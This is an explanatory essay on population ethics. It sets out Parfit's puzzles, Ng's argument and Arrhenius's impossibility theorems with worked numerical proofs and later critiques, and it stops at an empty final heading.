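# Gustaf Arrhenius's impossibility theorems in population ethics

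## What puzzle about future people did Parfit leave unsolved?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. Its central area, population axiology, studies when one population is better than another, where the two may differ in who belongs to them, how many members they have and how well those members' lives go. The field took its present shape when the British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), set out a group of puzzles that he could not solve. Since the late 1990s the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of impossibility theorems about them. Each theorem shows that no ranking of populations meets all of a short list of adequacy conditions, which are requirements that any acceptable ranking supposedly has to meet.

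Fairly ordinary decisions raise the question. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, mentions whether to have another child, whether to give life-saving treatment to the young before the old (the young may go on to have children), and how much to do to stop climate change from reducing the number of people the Earth can sustain. A theory about a fixed group of people does not settle such cases. In a fixed group, the outcome with the highest total welfare also has the highest average, so there is no need to choose between the two measures. When the size of the group varies, one outcome can have the highest total and another the highest average.

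### What a population axiology ranks

In this literature, a population is a finite set of possible lives, each with some level of welfare, meaning how well the whole life goes for the person who lives it. A population axiology ranks all possible populations by the relation "at least as good as". One population is better than another if it is at least as good as the other but the reverse does not hold. The comparisons hold other things equal, so neither population has more justice, liberty or desert than the other. The puzzles therefore arise for anyone, utilitarian or not, who thinks that welfare counts for something when nothing else is at stake.

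Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, defines a life as having neutral welfare if it has the same welfare as a life with no good or bad components. A life has positive welfare, and is worth living, if it is better than that for the person, and negative welfare if it is worse. Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good for a person and pain the only thing bad, so they count a life without either as neutral and a life whose pleasures outweigh its pains as positive. Other theories of welfare classify some lives differently. A hedonist would say that a life of a few happy days is worth living, while someone who thinks a good life needs friendship and achievement may disagree. The puzzles arise under any of these theories, so long as some lives have positive welfare and others have negative welfare.

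The notation n[w] means a population of n people who all have welfare w, and a plus sign joins groups, so 10[100] + 5[−20] is ten people with excellent lives and five with bad ones. The numbers are more precise than any real judgement of welfare could be, but they make the arguments easy to check.

Two structural assumptions also matter. Transitivity says that if one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Completeness says that of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other, so that no two are incomparable. "Not worse than" and "at least as good as" are equivalent if completeness holds but not otherwise, and this difference is important below.

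### Two simple views and what is wrong with them

For a population of n people with welfare levels w1, w2, …, wn, the two most obvious axiologies assign these values:

Total view: w1 + w2 + … + wn

Average view: (w1 + w2 + … + wn) / n

For a perfectly equal population n[w] the total is n × w and the average is simply w.

On the total view, 10[100] has a value of 1,000 and 2,000[1] has a value of 2,000, so the second population is better, although each of its members has a life barely worth living. However high the first population's welfare, a large enough second population is better, because m[1] has more value than n[w] whenever m exceeds n × w. The total view therefore implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives there is a better one made up only of lives barely worth living. Parfit stated it for populations of at least ten billion people and compared the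 larger population to a heap of milk bottles with a single drop in each, which may together hold the most milk. Arrhenius imagines the lives barely worth living as ones of potatoes and Muzak. He points out in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that Henry Sidgwick had already noticed the implication in 1874.

One objection is that nobody will ever choose between two such populations. Parfit replied that the choice is only technically impossible, since it would require more resources than exist but no change in the laws of nature. He added that we can understand the case, because we know roughly what a life barely worth living would be like and only have to suppose very many of them. That seems enough to test a principle that claims to cover every case.

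The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because an average of 1 is lower than an average of 100 however many people live at 1, but it goes wrong in other cases. In a case Parfit named Hell Three, sadistic tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing and truthfully promise that any children these people have will suffer slightly less. Suppose 1,000 victims live at −100 and could have 1,000 children at −90. Having the children would raise the average from −100 to −95, so the average view implies that the victims ought to have them, even though each child's life would be bad for that child and nobody else would benefit.

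The average view also has implausible implications for happy populations. If Adam and Eve had lived wonderful lives and a billion billion people had then lived lives almost as good, the later people would have made the outcome worse on this view. The value of having a child today would also depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, but Parfit remarked that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. The view also implies that adding tormented people can be better than adding happy ones, a defect that Arrhenius later named the Sadistic Conclusion.

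Parfit therefore wanted a third theory, which he called Theory X. It had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and solve the Mere Addition Paradox. It also had to explain what is wrong with choosing a worse future when that choice determines who will live in it, so none of those people could have had a better life (the Non-Identity Problem). Finally, it could not limit the value of extra good lives while leaving the disvalue of extra bad ones unlimited, because that leads to what he called the Absurd Conclusion.

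### The Mere Addition Paradox

The paradox compares three populations. Parfit drew them as blocks without figures, but these numbers fit his description:

- A = 10[100]
- A+ = 10[100] + 10[50]
- B = 20[80]

A+ contains everyone in A, just as well off, and ten extra people who are worse off but whose lives are well worth living. The extra people affect nobody else, and their existence involves no social injustice. Parfit ensured this by imagining the two groups on opposite sides of the Atlantic before anyone had crossed it. He called adding people in this way "mere addition". B has as many people as A+, all equally well off, but somewhat worse off than the people in A.

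Three judgements now look right: A+ is not worse than A, B is better than A+, and B is worse than A, since B has twice as many people but they are all worse off than the people in A. These judgements cannot all be true, because if A+ is worse than B and B is worse than A, then A+ is worse than A, which contradicts the first judgement.

One might object to the first judgement that A+ contains inequality and A does not. Parfit granted that the inequality is a bad feature of A+, but he thought it would be better if the extra people were as well off as the others, not if they had never lived. Another objection is that the argument is a trick, because the original people are worse off in B than in A. Parfit replied by supposing that A+ was the actual state of the world in, say, the ninth century, and that it never turned into B. Anyone who thinks it was bad that the worse-off group ever lived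 must then think so from comparing A and A+ alone. It does not help to argue that A+ must be worse than A because it is worse than B, since one could use the same kind of argument against any of the three judgements.

The second judgement is at least as hard to give up. In the move from A+ to B, the better-off people lose 20 each and an equal number of worse-off people gain 30 each, so both equality and total welfare increase. Anyone who rejects this judgement would have to hold that the fortunes of the best-off matter more than those of the worst-off. Parfit called this the Elitist View and thought few people could accept it once they applied it to the actual world.

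Parfit saw that even if the argument is repeated, from B to a still larger C and so on down to Z, where lives are barely worth living, Z may still be worse than A. He thought that populations, like writers, may be only roughly comparable. There may be a novelist and a poet neither of whom is worse than the other, and a second poet may be slightly better than the first without being better than the novelist. "Not worse than" is therefore not transitive. The argument shows that B is not worse than A, and that C is not worse than B, but C may still be worse than A. Only someone who believes that mere addition makes things better, and not just no worse, can conclude that each population is better than the one before, all the way to Z.

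Parfit also had a stronger version of the argument. It begins with twenty billion people who all have extremely good lives. The first change makes all of them even better off and adds an enormous number of people in other solar systems, whose lives are poor but not so deprived that living them is bad in itself. Each later change takes a little from some of the better-off and gives several times as much to an equal number of the worse-off, until everybody has a poor life. Every change looks like an improvement, and if each one is, the final population is better than the first, because "better than" is transitive. Parfit found this conclusion very repugnant and had no answer to it. At the end of the book he wrote, "I failed to discover X", but he believed others could succeed.

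### Ng's proof that there is no Theory X

Five years later the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, argued that nobody could. He replaced Parfit's judgements about particular cases with two general principles:

- The Mere Addition Principle: adding people with positive welfare, without affecting anyone else, does not make a population worse.
- The Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle: if two populations are the same size, and one of them has perfect equality and a higher total than the other, which is unequal, then the equal one is better.

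The second principle is weaker than its name suggests. It only excludes axiologies on which a population can be better for being more unequal, even with less welfare. The total view, for example, satisfies it without giving equality any value of its own. As Greaves observes, hardly anyone thinks inequality is a positive good.

Together the principles imply the Repugnant Conclusion. Let welfare 100 be an excellent life and anything up to 3 a life barely worth living, and compare:

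| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A = 10[100] | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ = 10[100] + 990[1] | 1,990 | 1.99 |
| Z = 1000[3] | 3,000 | 3 |

A+ is A with 990 extra people whose lives are worth living, so A+ is not worse than A by the Mere Addition Principle, and is therefore at least as good as A by completeness. Z has the same number of people as A+, with perfect equality and higher total welfare, so Z is better than A+ by the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle. Z is therefore better than A by transitivity.

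The same argument works with other figures. If we start with n people at welfare level w, add m people at a very low positive level v, and then put everyone at a level z slightly above v, the original people lose a total of n × (w − z) and the new people gain m × (z − v). The gain exceeds the loss if m is large enough. In the example, the loss is 970 and the gain is 1,980. Ng's own illustration, which the blog post *No Theory X in Shining Armour* reproduces, is more extreme. It starts with a billion people with a billion units of welfare each, adds a billion trillion people with one unit each, and then puts everyone at 1.01.

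So no axiology can satisfy both principles and avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view satisfies both and therefore implies the conclusion. The average view satisfies Non-Anti-Egalitarianism but violates Mere Addition, since it ranks A+ far below A. The compromises between the two views that philosophers had begun to propose must also either violate a principle or imply the Repugnant Conclusion. Ng concluded that we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion when we compare populations impartially.

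Ng's result resembles Parfit's paradox, but it differs in ways that matter for what came later. Parfit's B is a population of people who live well, and he needed many steps to get from there to Z. Ng gets there in one, so he doesn't have to chain together "not worse than" judgements. He still needs completeness to conclude that Z is better than A. Without it, the argument shows only that Z is not worse, which is why Ng described Z as "better than or at least not worse than" A. Most people who find the Repugnant Conclusion hard to believe would find the weaker claim hard to believe too.

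Ng's single step from A+ to Z is easier to doubt than Parfit's step from A+ to B. In Parfit's step, equal numbers of people gain and lose, and the gains are larger, whereas in Ng's, ten people fall from 100 to 3 so that 990 others can rise from 1 to 3. Someone who is not an elitist in Parfit's sense might still doubt that many tiny gains make up for such losses. This is one reason to agree with the claim in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) that Ng's assumptions are stronger than Parfit's. Another is that mere addition is easiest to doubt when the added lives are barely worth living, as they are in Ng's case, while the extra people in Parfit's first case live well.

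Many writers doubted the Mere Addition Principle. Ng advised those who could not accept the Repugnant Conclusion to drop the principle, and the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson said it was better to give up the principle than to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Others object that adding badly off people to an equal population creates great inequality. Even Parfit had reservations. In a referee report that Arrhenius quotes, he wrote that most people find it easy to believe that A+ is worse than A if the extra lives are only just worth living. Greaves finds this belief puzzling, since the extra people are if anything glad to be alive and hurt no one, but she agrees that it is common.

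For anyone who doubts the Mere Addition Principle, Ng's proof is a good argument against that principle and leaves the search for Theory X open. Arrhenius noted in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* that the earlier results all relied on some version of the principle. To end the search, someone would have to derive a contradiction from conditions that people who had given up the principle still accepted.

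## What did Arrhenius prove in 2000, and how?

In "An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies", Arrhenius derived a contradiction without assuming the Mere Addition Principle. He instead required a ranking to avoid the Sadistic Conclusion, the claim that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare when neither addition affects anyone else. This requirement looks much harder to reject. He began with three theories that philosophers and economists had proposed as alternatives to the total and average views.

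### Three theories that fail

Ng gave a precise form to an idea of the philosopher Thomas Hurka, on which extra people count for less as the population grows. His theory X' multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly:

Theory X': f(n) × average welfare, where f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ and 0 < k < 1

With k = 0.9, f is 1 for one person, 1.9 for two and 2.71 for three, and it never reaches 10. A population at welfare level 1 therefore has a value below 10 however large it is, while 10[100] has a value of about 651, so the theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But for large populations it behaves like the average view, and it shares that view's main defect even for small ones. Suppose there is one person at 100, and we can add either two people at 1 or one person at −1:

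- 1[100] + 2[1] has a value of 2.71 × 34, or about 92.
- 1[100] + 1[−1] has a value of 1.9 × 49.5, or about 94.

The theory ranks adding the unhappy person as better, so it implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Theory X' also implies that adding a bad life can improve a population in which everyone has a bad life. Adding a person at −1 to a population of one person at −100 raises its value from −100 to about −96. A different dampening function f would not help. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) point out in *Revisiting variable-value population principles* that theories of this type imply the Sadistic Conclusion whenever f has an upper bound, and the Repugnant Conclusion whenever it has none.

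The philosopher Theodore Sider dampened the value of each person's welfare instead. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, lined up the people with positive or neutral welfare from best off to worst off, and the people with negative welfare from worst off upwards. In each line the first person counts in full and each later person counts for less:

GV: (u1 + k·u2 + k²·u3 + …) + (v1 + k·v2 + k²·v3 + …), again with 0 < k < 1

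GV satisfies the Mere Addition Principle. Adding a person with positive welfare pushes everyone below them back one place, but each existing place then belongs to someone at least as well off as its previous holder, and there is one more place at the end. However, GV can favor inequality. With k = 0.9, two people at 50 have a value of 50 + 45 = 95, while one at 69 and one at 30 have a value of 69 + 27 = 96, so the second population is better on GV even though it is unequal and has a lower total. Sider did not advocate the theory, partly because of its extreme results about distributive justice. Arrhenius adds an example from Krister Bykvist. In a world crowded with people in torment, one more tormented life counts for almost nothing, whereas a first life barely worth living counts in full, so GV implies that it is better to create both than neither.

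Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson defended critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed positive amount c, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up:

Critical-level utilitarianism: (w1 − c) + (w2 − c) + … + (wn − c)

Lives between zero and c are worth living but make the outcome worse, so no number of lives barely worth living can outweigh a population of excellent ones. If c is 10, however, adding three people at 5 lowers the value by 15, while adding one person at −1 lowers it by only 11, so the Sadistic Conclusion follows. A world in which everyone's life is worth living can even be worse than a world of torment, since 1,000 people at −100 have a value of −110,000 and 22,001 people at 5 have a slightly lower one. A larger population can also be worse than a smaller one even if everyone in it is better off. For example, 20 people at 5 are worse than 10 people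 at 4.

### The six conditions

The theorem concerns welfarist axiologies, which rank all possible populations solely by people's welfare. Arrhenius assumes that the ranking is transitive and complete, and requires it to satisfy three principles:

- **Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has higher welfare than anyone in the other, then the first is better.
- **Addition:** suppose that adding a group of people, all worse off than the original people, makes a population worse. Then adding a larger group, all worse off than the first group, is at least as bad.
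- **Minimal Non-Extreme Priority:** there is a number n such that, whatever the background population, adding n people with very high welfare and one person with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.

The ranking must also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, and the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. The last is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare. Avoiding it is a weaker requirement than Ng's Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle, which requires the equal population to be better rather than just not worse.

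The Addition Principle is the least familiar of the six, and Arrhenius supports it mainly by observing that every theory in the literature satisfied it. On the average view, for instance, adding people below the average is bad, and adding more people who are further below it is worse.

The theorem needs Minimal Non-Extreme Priority to rule out maximin, the view that a population is better if its worst-off member is better off. Maximin satisfies Dominance and Addition and avoids all three conclusions. But it also implies that adding a million excellent lives and one life at −1 is worse than adding a million and one lives at 1. On this view, a small gain for one person outweighs an enormous loss for any number of others. Minimal Non-Extreme Priority excludes only theories this extreme, since n can be any number, however large.

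### The proof

The proof needs four levels of very low positive welfare, here 1, 2, 3 and 4. Very high welfare is 100 and slightly negative welfare is −1. The letters, apart from A, stand for different populations from those in Parfit's paradox:

| Name | Population | Name | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10[100] | A' | 5[100] |
| B | 6[4] | E | 1[−1] |
| C | 1505[3] | F | 1500[1] |
| D | 1515[4] | G | 1515[2] |

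The first half shows that adding B to A is at least as good as adding C to A.

1. A is at least as good as D. If a ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, there is some population of excellent lives that no population of lives barely worth living is better than. Let A be such a population. By completeness, A is at least as good as D.
2. D is at least as good as A + C. Both have 1,515 people, but D is perfectly equal with an average of 4, and A + C is unequal with an average of about 3.64. Since the ranking avoids the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, A + C is not better than D, and completeness does the rest.
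3. A is therefore at least as good as A + C, by transitivity.
4. A + B is at least as good as A + C. Suppose not. Then A + B is worse than A + C, by completeness, and so worse than A, by step 3. Adding B to A would thus be bad. But C has more people than B, all of them worse off than the people in B, so by the Addition Principle adding C is at least as bad as adding B. That contradicts the supposition.

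The second half brings in the person at −1.

5. A + A' + F is at least as good as A + A' + E. One adds 1,500 people with positive welfare to A + A', and the other adds one person with negative welfare. Avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion, together with completeness, gives the result.
6. G is at least as good as A + A' + F. Both have 1,515 people, but G is perfectly equal with an average of 2, and A + A' + F is unequal with an average of about 1.98. This again follows from avoiding the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, with completeness.
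7. A + A' + E is at least as good as A + B, by Minimal Non-Extreme Priority. Five excellent lives and one slightly bad one make at least as good an addition to A as six lives at 4.
8. A + C is better than G, by Dominance. Both have 1,515 people, and everyone in A + C has at least 3, while everyone in G has 2.

By step 6, G is at least as good as A + A' + F, which is at least as good as A + A' + E by step 5. A + A' + E is at least as good as A + B by step 7, and A + B is at least as good as A + C by step 4. By transitivity, G is at least as good as A + C. But by step 8, G is worse than A + C, so no ranking can meet all six conditions.

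The numbers for A and A' are small only for illustration. The conditions guarantee only that some numbers are large enough, so ten excellent lives may be too few to be at least as good as any number of lives at 4, and five may be too few to make up for a life at −1. Whatever numbers are needed, we can choose the size of F to match. With these welfare levels, F must have more than 98 times as many people as A and A' together. If A had ten billion people and A' had a million, a little over 980 billion people in F would be enough.

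Each familiar theory breaks the chain somewhere. The values below use k = 0.9 for theory X' and GV, a critical level of 10, and the worst-off person's welfare for maximin:

| Theory | Ranking in the example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | D (6,060) above A (1,000) | Repugnant Conclusion |
| Average view | A + A' + E (93.7) above A + A' + F (1.98) | Sadistic Conclusion |
| Theory X' | A + A' + E (763) above A + A' + F (19.8) | Sadistic Conclusion |
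| Critical-level utilitarianism | A + A' + E (1,339) above A + A' + F (−12,150) | Sadistic Conclusion |
| GV | A + A' + F (796) above G (20) | Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion |
| Maximin | A + B (4) above A + A' + E (−1) | Violates Minimal Non-Extreme Priority |

### Where one might object

The proof uses completeness in steps 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Without it, we could infer in step 1 only that A is either at least as good as D or incomparable with it, and similarly in the other steps. Arrhenius accepts that the proof fails without completeness, though he had another theorem that does not assume it.

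Steps 2 and 6 can be doubted for a different reason. In the move from A + A' + F to G, fifteen people lose excellent lives so that 1,500 others can rise from 1 to 2. This is much like the step in Ng's argument that was easiest to doubt. Parfit suggested to Arrhenius that equality and a higher total might not make a population better if the good things in its members' lives were of much worse quality. Arrhenius replied that we can suppose that the good things are of the same quality in both populations and only more evenly distributed in one. That is possible if a life at 2 contains great joys that barely outweigh its miseries. If it is a life of potatoes and Muzak, the reply doesn't apply, and someone who thinks that no quantity of such things makes up for losing the best things in life will still reject the step.

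Others may object that welfare is not the only thing that matters. Perhaps making people better off is no improvement if they are all wrongdoers who do not deserve it, in which case Dominance is false as a general principle. If liberty matters too, and we cannot weigh it against welfare, some populations may be incomparable. Arrhenius answers that the contradiction still arises if we hold these other values equal, as in Parfit's puzzles. The proof allows everyone in these populations to be equally deserving and equally free. We cannot hold equality of welfare constant in the same way, because D and A + C must differ in it. But a ranking that gives weight to how welfare is distributed still depends only on people's welfare, so the theorem already covers it.

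### Can a ranking avoid both conclusions after all?

The economist Norihito Sakamoto has constructed rankings that seem to do what the theorem rules out. Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, defines the Sadistic Conclusion essentially as Arrhenius does. His requirement for avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is slightly weaker, since it asks only that some population with positive welfare be at least as good as any number of people at one particular positive level. This difference does not explain the result, because his rankings can also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in Arrhenius's sense. The theorem does not rule them out because they violate Minimal Non-Extreme Priority.

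One of these rankings adds two quantities. The first rises with total welfare but has an upper limit. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare (for n people, the nth root of the product of their welfare levels), which Sakamoto sets to zero if even one person has neutral or negative welfare. Suppose the limit is 1,000 and there are a trillion people at 100. The first quantity may then be almost 1,000 and the second is 100, for a total of about 1,100. Adding six people at 4 hardly changes this. Adding five people at 100 and one at −1 instead reduces it to at most 1,000, because the geometric mean drops to zero and the first quantity has almost no room to rise. The same happens with any number of added excellent lives if the background population is large enough.

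The other ranking compares the people with neutral or negative welfare first, and considers those with positive welfare only to break ties. It compares those with positive welfare using a version of theory X', which needs a dampening function with an upper bound to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. On this ranking, one person at −1 outweighs any number of excellent lives, as on maximin. Sakamoto does not recommend either ranking. He describes a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people and shows that, on the first ranking, adding a single life at zero can ruin its value. He calls such results unacceptable.

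He also proves an impossibility theorem, which points to the same difficulty. Its most contestable condition is that adding a person with neutral welfare (zero) to a happy population doesn't make things worse if the others gain enough. If tiny changes in welfare never suddenly change the ranking of populations of given sizes, avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion implies that adding one person at zero is exactly as good as adding a million. So we can improve the lives of an excellent population, add one person at zero, replace that person with as many people at zero as we like, and share out the welfare equally. If equal sharing never makes things worse, the result is a huge population barely above zero that is at least as good as the original. Making everyone in it slightly better off yields the Repugnant Conclusion.

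A simpler ranking puts every one-person population above every larger one and compares all others by total welfare. Cato and Harada (2023), in *A simple impossibility theorem in population ethics*, use it to show that a ranking can avoid both conclusions while meeting some very modest requirements. The ranking is still sadistic on Arrhenius's definition, which allows the background population to be empty, because it puts one person at welfare −1 above two people at 1. Favouring single people only if they have positive welfare would fix this, but the ranking would still violate the Addition Principle. Adding one person at 2 to a person at 100 would make things worse, but adding a thousand people at 1 instead would be less bad, because the total would be higher.

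More seriously, avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion may be no easier to accept than the Mere Addition Principle. *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion* (Franz and Spears 2020) proves that, under some modest assumptions, any view that avoids the Sadistic Conclusion must accept the Mere Addition Principle. Suppose adding a person at welfare level 1 makes some population worse. Adding a person at 0 instead must make it worse still, since a population is worse if one member is worse off and nobody is better off. Franz and Spears also assume that if adding some people at a given level is bad, then adding some larger number of people at that level is worse. So there is a number of people at 0 whose addition is worse than adding one. If tiny changes in welfare make no sudden difference, we can lower the one person slightly below zero and raise the many slightly above it without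 reversing the ranking, and the Sadistic Conclusion follows. Maximin escapes this argument because, once there is a person at 0, adding more of them makes no difference.

Arrhenius's theorem does not assume that tiny changes make no sudden difference, so it also covers rankings to which this argument does not apply. But most of the theories people have defended satisfy the argument's assumptions, and anyone who holds one of them and rejects the Mere Addition Principle is already committed to the Sadistic Conclusion. One may take that as a further reason to keep the Mere Addition Principle, or as a reason to find the Sadistic Conclusion less shocking. Franz and Spears report that Bossert takes the second view and accepts the Sadistic Conclusion because, for someone who believes in a positive critical level, neither of the two additions was attractive to begin with.

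## How do the later theorems get by with weaker assumptions?

The theorem in the 2000 article assumes completeness, and at two points in its proof a few people lose excellent lives so that many others can gain a little. None of Arrhenius's six numbered theorems needs completeness. The proof of the strongest also builds such a trade out of many slight ones, each of which is hard to refuse, rather than requiring it to be accepted all at once.

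Arrhenius proved the first four of the six theorems in his doctoral thesis, *Future Generations* (2000). The fifth followed in 2003 and the sixth in 2009, with a revised version in 2011. The thesis also has a fifth and sixth theorem, but these are different and concern what one ought to choose. The article's theorem is not one of the six. In 2016 the philosopher Teruji Thomas restated all six as derivations of some repugnant conclusion in *Reconstructing Arrhenius’s Impossibility Theorems*. Each uses Egalitarian Dominance, the principle that a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.

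| Theorem | Year | Conditions besides Egalitarian Dominance | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000 | Quantity | Repugnant Conclusion |
| 2 | 2000 | Dominance Addition, Inequality Aversion | Repugnant Conclusion |
| 3 | 2000 | Inequality Aversion, Non-Sadism, Non-Extreme Priority | Repugnant Addition |
| 4 | 2000 | Non-Elitism, General Non-Extreme Priority, Weak Non-Sadism | Repugnant Addition |
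| 5 | 2003 | Dominance Addition, General Non-Elitism, General Non-Extreme Priority | Very Repugnant Conclusion |
| 6 | 2009, 2011 | Non-Elitism, General Non-Extreme Priority, Weak Non-Sadism | A weaker form of Very Repugnant Addition |

Repugnant Addition says that, for some background population, adding enough lives barely worth living is better than adding any given number of excellent lives. The conditions of the first three theorems are:

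- **Quantity:** for any number of people at a positive level, some larger number at a slightly lower level is at least as good.
- **Dominance Addition:** if we make everyone better off and add people with positive welfare, the result is at least as good as the original. (Arrhenius usually says only "not worse", which gives slightly weaker conclusions.)
- **Inequality Aversion:** take any number of people at a high level and any two lower levels. If enough others are at the lowest level, it is at least as good for everyone to be at the middle one.
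- **Non-Sadism:** adding people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding people with negative welfare.
- **Non-Extreme Priority:** essentially the article's Minimal Non-Extreme Priority.

The first theorem is the simplest. By Quantity, for any number of people at welfare level 100, some larger number at 99 is at least as good, as is some still larger number at 98, and so on down to 2. By Egalitarian Dominance, the same number of people at 3 is better than that last population. The second theorem develops Ng's argument. It goes from n people at 100 to n people at 101 plus c people at 1, then to everyone at 2, then to everyone at 3. Someone who rejects the Mere Addition Principle may still accept the first step, because the original people gain when the others are added.

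### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, so the theorems that derive it are no objection to their view. The fifth and sixth theorems are meant to challenge these philosophers too. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is that for any population of excellent lives, and any number of terrible lives, there is a better population made up of those terrible lives and lives barely worth living. The total view implies it. For example, 10[100] has a total welfare of 1,000, while 1,000[−100] + 101,001[1] has a total welfare of 1,001.

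One can accept that enough slightly good lives are better than a few excellent ones but deny that they make up for torment. Arrhenius suggests that one might do this by giving suffering more weight than positive welfare, but a fixed extra weight isn't enough. If negative welfare counts a thousand times as much, making up for the suffering just takes about a hundred million lives at 1 instead of about a hundred thousand. To reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion, one has to hold that there is an amount of suffering that no number of lives barely worth living can make up for.

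### The conditions of the sixth theorem

The sixth theorem has four conditions besides Egalitarian Dominance. Here, a gain "makes up for" a loss if the resulting population is at least as good as the original.

- **General Non-Extreme Priority:** for any welfare level there is a number n such that, whatever the background population, lifting n people from lives barely worth living to excellent lives makes up for one person's slight fall to that level.
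- **Non-Elitism:** if a better-off person falls slightly, lifting enough worse-off people to that person's new level makes up for it. The background population may contain only people whose welfare lies between the two starting levels.
- **Weak Non-Sadism:** there is some number of lives, at some negative level, such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives.
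- **Weak Quality Addition:** for any background population there is a number of excellent lives and a number of terrible lives such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

These requirements are very modest. The number of tortured lives in Weak Non-Sadism could be a trillion, so a ranking can imply the Sadistic Conclusion and still satisfy it. Even so, each of the familiar theories violates at least one requirement. Critical-level theories violate Weak Non-Sadism. If the critical level is 10, each added life at 5 makes things worse by the same amount, so adding enough of them is worse than adding a trillion tortured lives. The average view and theory X' violate it too, because a trillion tortured lives hardly affect the average of a large enough happy population, while enough lives at 1 lower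 it almost to 1. Maximin violates General Non-Extreme Priority. Sider's GV violates Non-Elitism when the background population is large, since the people at the bottom then get almost no weight. The total view violates Weak Quality Addition.

### How slight trades add up

In this example, 100 is an excellent life, −100 is a terrible one, and 1, 2 and 3 are lives barely worth living, with each whole number slightly better than the last. Thomas compares a slight difference to the benefit of eating a gram of chocolate, so a realistic series would have far more levels, but their number only needs to be finite.

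Suppose that raising two people always makes up for one slight loss, and that one person is at 5 and 26 people are at 1. First, the person at 5 falls to 4, and two of the others rise to 4. Then these three fall to 3, and six others rise to 3. Finally, these nine fall to 2, and the remaining eighteen rise to 2. By Non-Elitism, each change gives a population at least as good as the one before, so 27[2] is at least as good as 1[5] + 26[1]. If the best-off person starts at 100, the same method needs about 6 × 10⁴⁶ people at 1, an enormous but finite number. In general, for any number of excellent lives, if there are enough people at 1, it is at least as good for everyone to be at 2. Thomas calls this result Inequality-Averse Addition.

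General Non-Extreme Priority works in a similar way. A person can fall from 3 to −100 in 103 slight steps. If lifting a thousand people from 3 to 100 makes up for each step, lifting 103,000 makes up for the whole fall. For m people who fall, we need m times as many who rise. Thomas calls this Sufficient Tradeoffs.

### The proof

Let n be any number of excellent lives, and let d be the number of terrible lives in Weak Non-Sadism, which we can suppose are at −100. In Thomas's chain each population is at least as good as the one above it, and the last is strictly better:

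| Line | Population | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n[100] + b[3] + 2d[3] | Starting point |
| 2 | n[100] + b[100] + 2d[−100] | Sufficient Tradeoffs, if b is large enough |
| 3 | n[100] + b[100] + c[1] + f[2] | Weak Non-Sadism, used once for the people at 1 and once for those at 2 |
| 4 | (n + b + c + f)[2] | Inequality-Averse Addition, if c is large enough |
| 5 | (n + b + c + f)[3] | Egalitarian Dominance |

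For the total view, the values n = 10, d = 1, b = 3, c = 1,300 and f = 10 would work. They give totals of 1,015, 1,100, 2,620, 2,646 and 3,969.

Lines 1 and 5 both contain a group K of b + 2d people at 3. Apart from K, line 1 has n excellent lives, while line 5 has n + c + f − 2d lives at 3. So adding these lives at 3 to K is better than adding the n excellent lives. This is Repugnant Addition, and it completes the proof of the fourth theorem. The number of added lives at 3 can be as large as we like because f can be.

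The proof of the sixth theorem needs three more lines. Let m be any number of terrible lives, and let h be the number of people whose rise in welfare from 3 to 100 makes up for m people's fall from 3 to −100.

| Line | Population | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | K + h[100] + n[100] | Starting point |
| 7 | K + h[3] + m[3] + r[3] | Better than line 6 by Repugnant Addition, if r is large enough |
| 8 | K + h[100] + m[−100] + r[3] | At least as good as line 7 by Sufficient Tradeoffs |

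Lines 6 and 8 share the background K + h[100]. Given this background, it is better to add m terrible lives and r lives barely worth living than to add n excellent lives, however large n is. Very Repugnant Addition, which Arrhenius claimed to derive, is stronger because it requires a single background for which this holds whatever m is. The chain does not establish that, because its background depends on m, so it does not yet contradict Weak Quality Addition as stated above.

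Each condition used here ranks one population as better than another or at least as good, so linking the lines requires transitivity but not completeness. The numbers for welfare levels only indicate their order. Arrhenius says that the theorem assumes only such an order of welfare, which may be incomplete. This slightly understates the assumptions because, as Erik Carlson points out in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* (2015), calling a difference "slight" already involves some comparison of differences.

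Arrhenius's theorem would still hold if we could measure everyone's welfare exactly. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a social one meets certain mild conditions, and economists often respond to it by allowing comparisons of welfare between people. Arrhenius's theorem already allows these comparisons, so the same response does not avoid it.

### The mistake in the original proof

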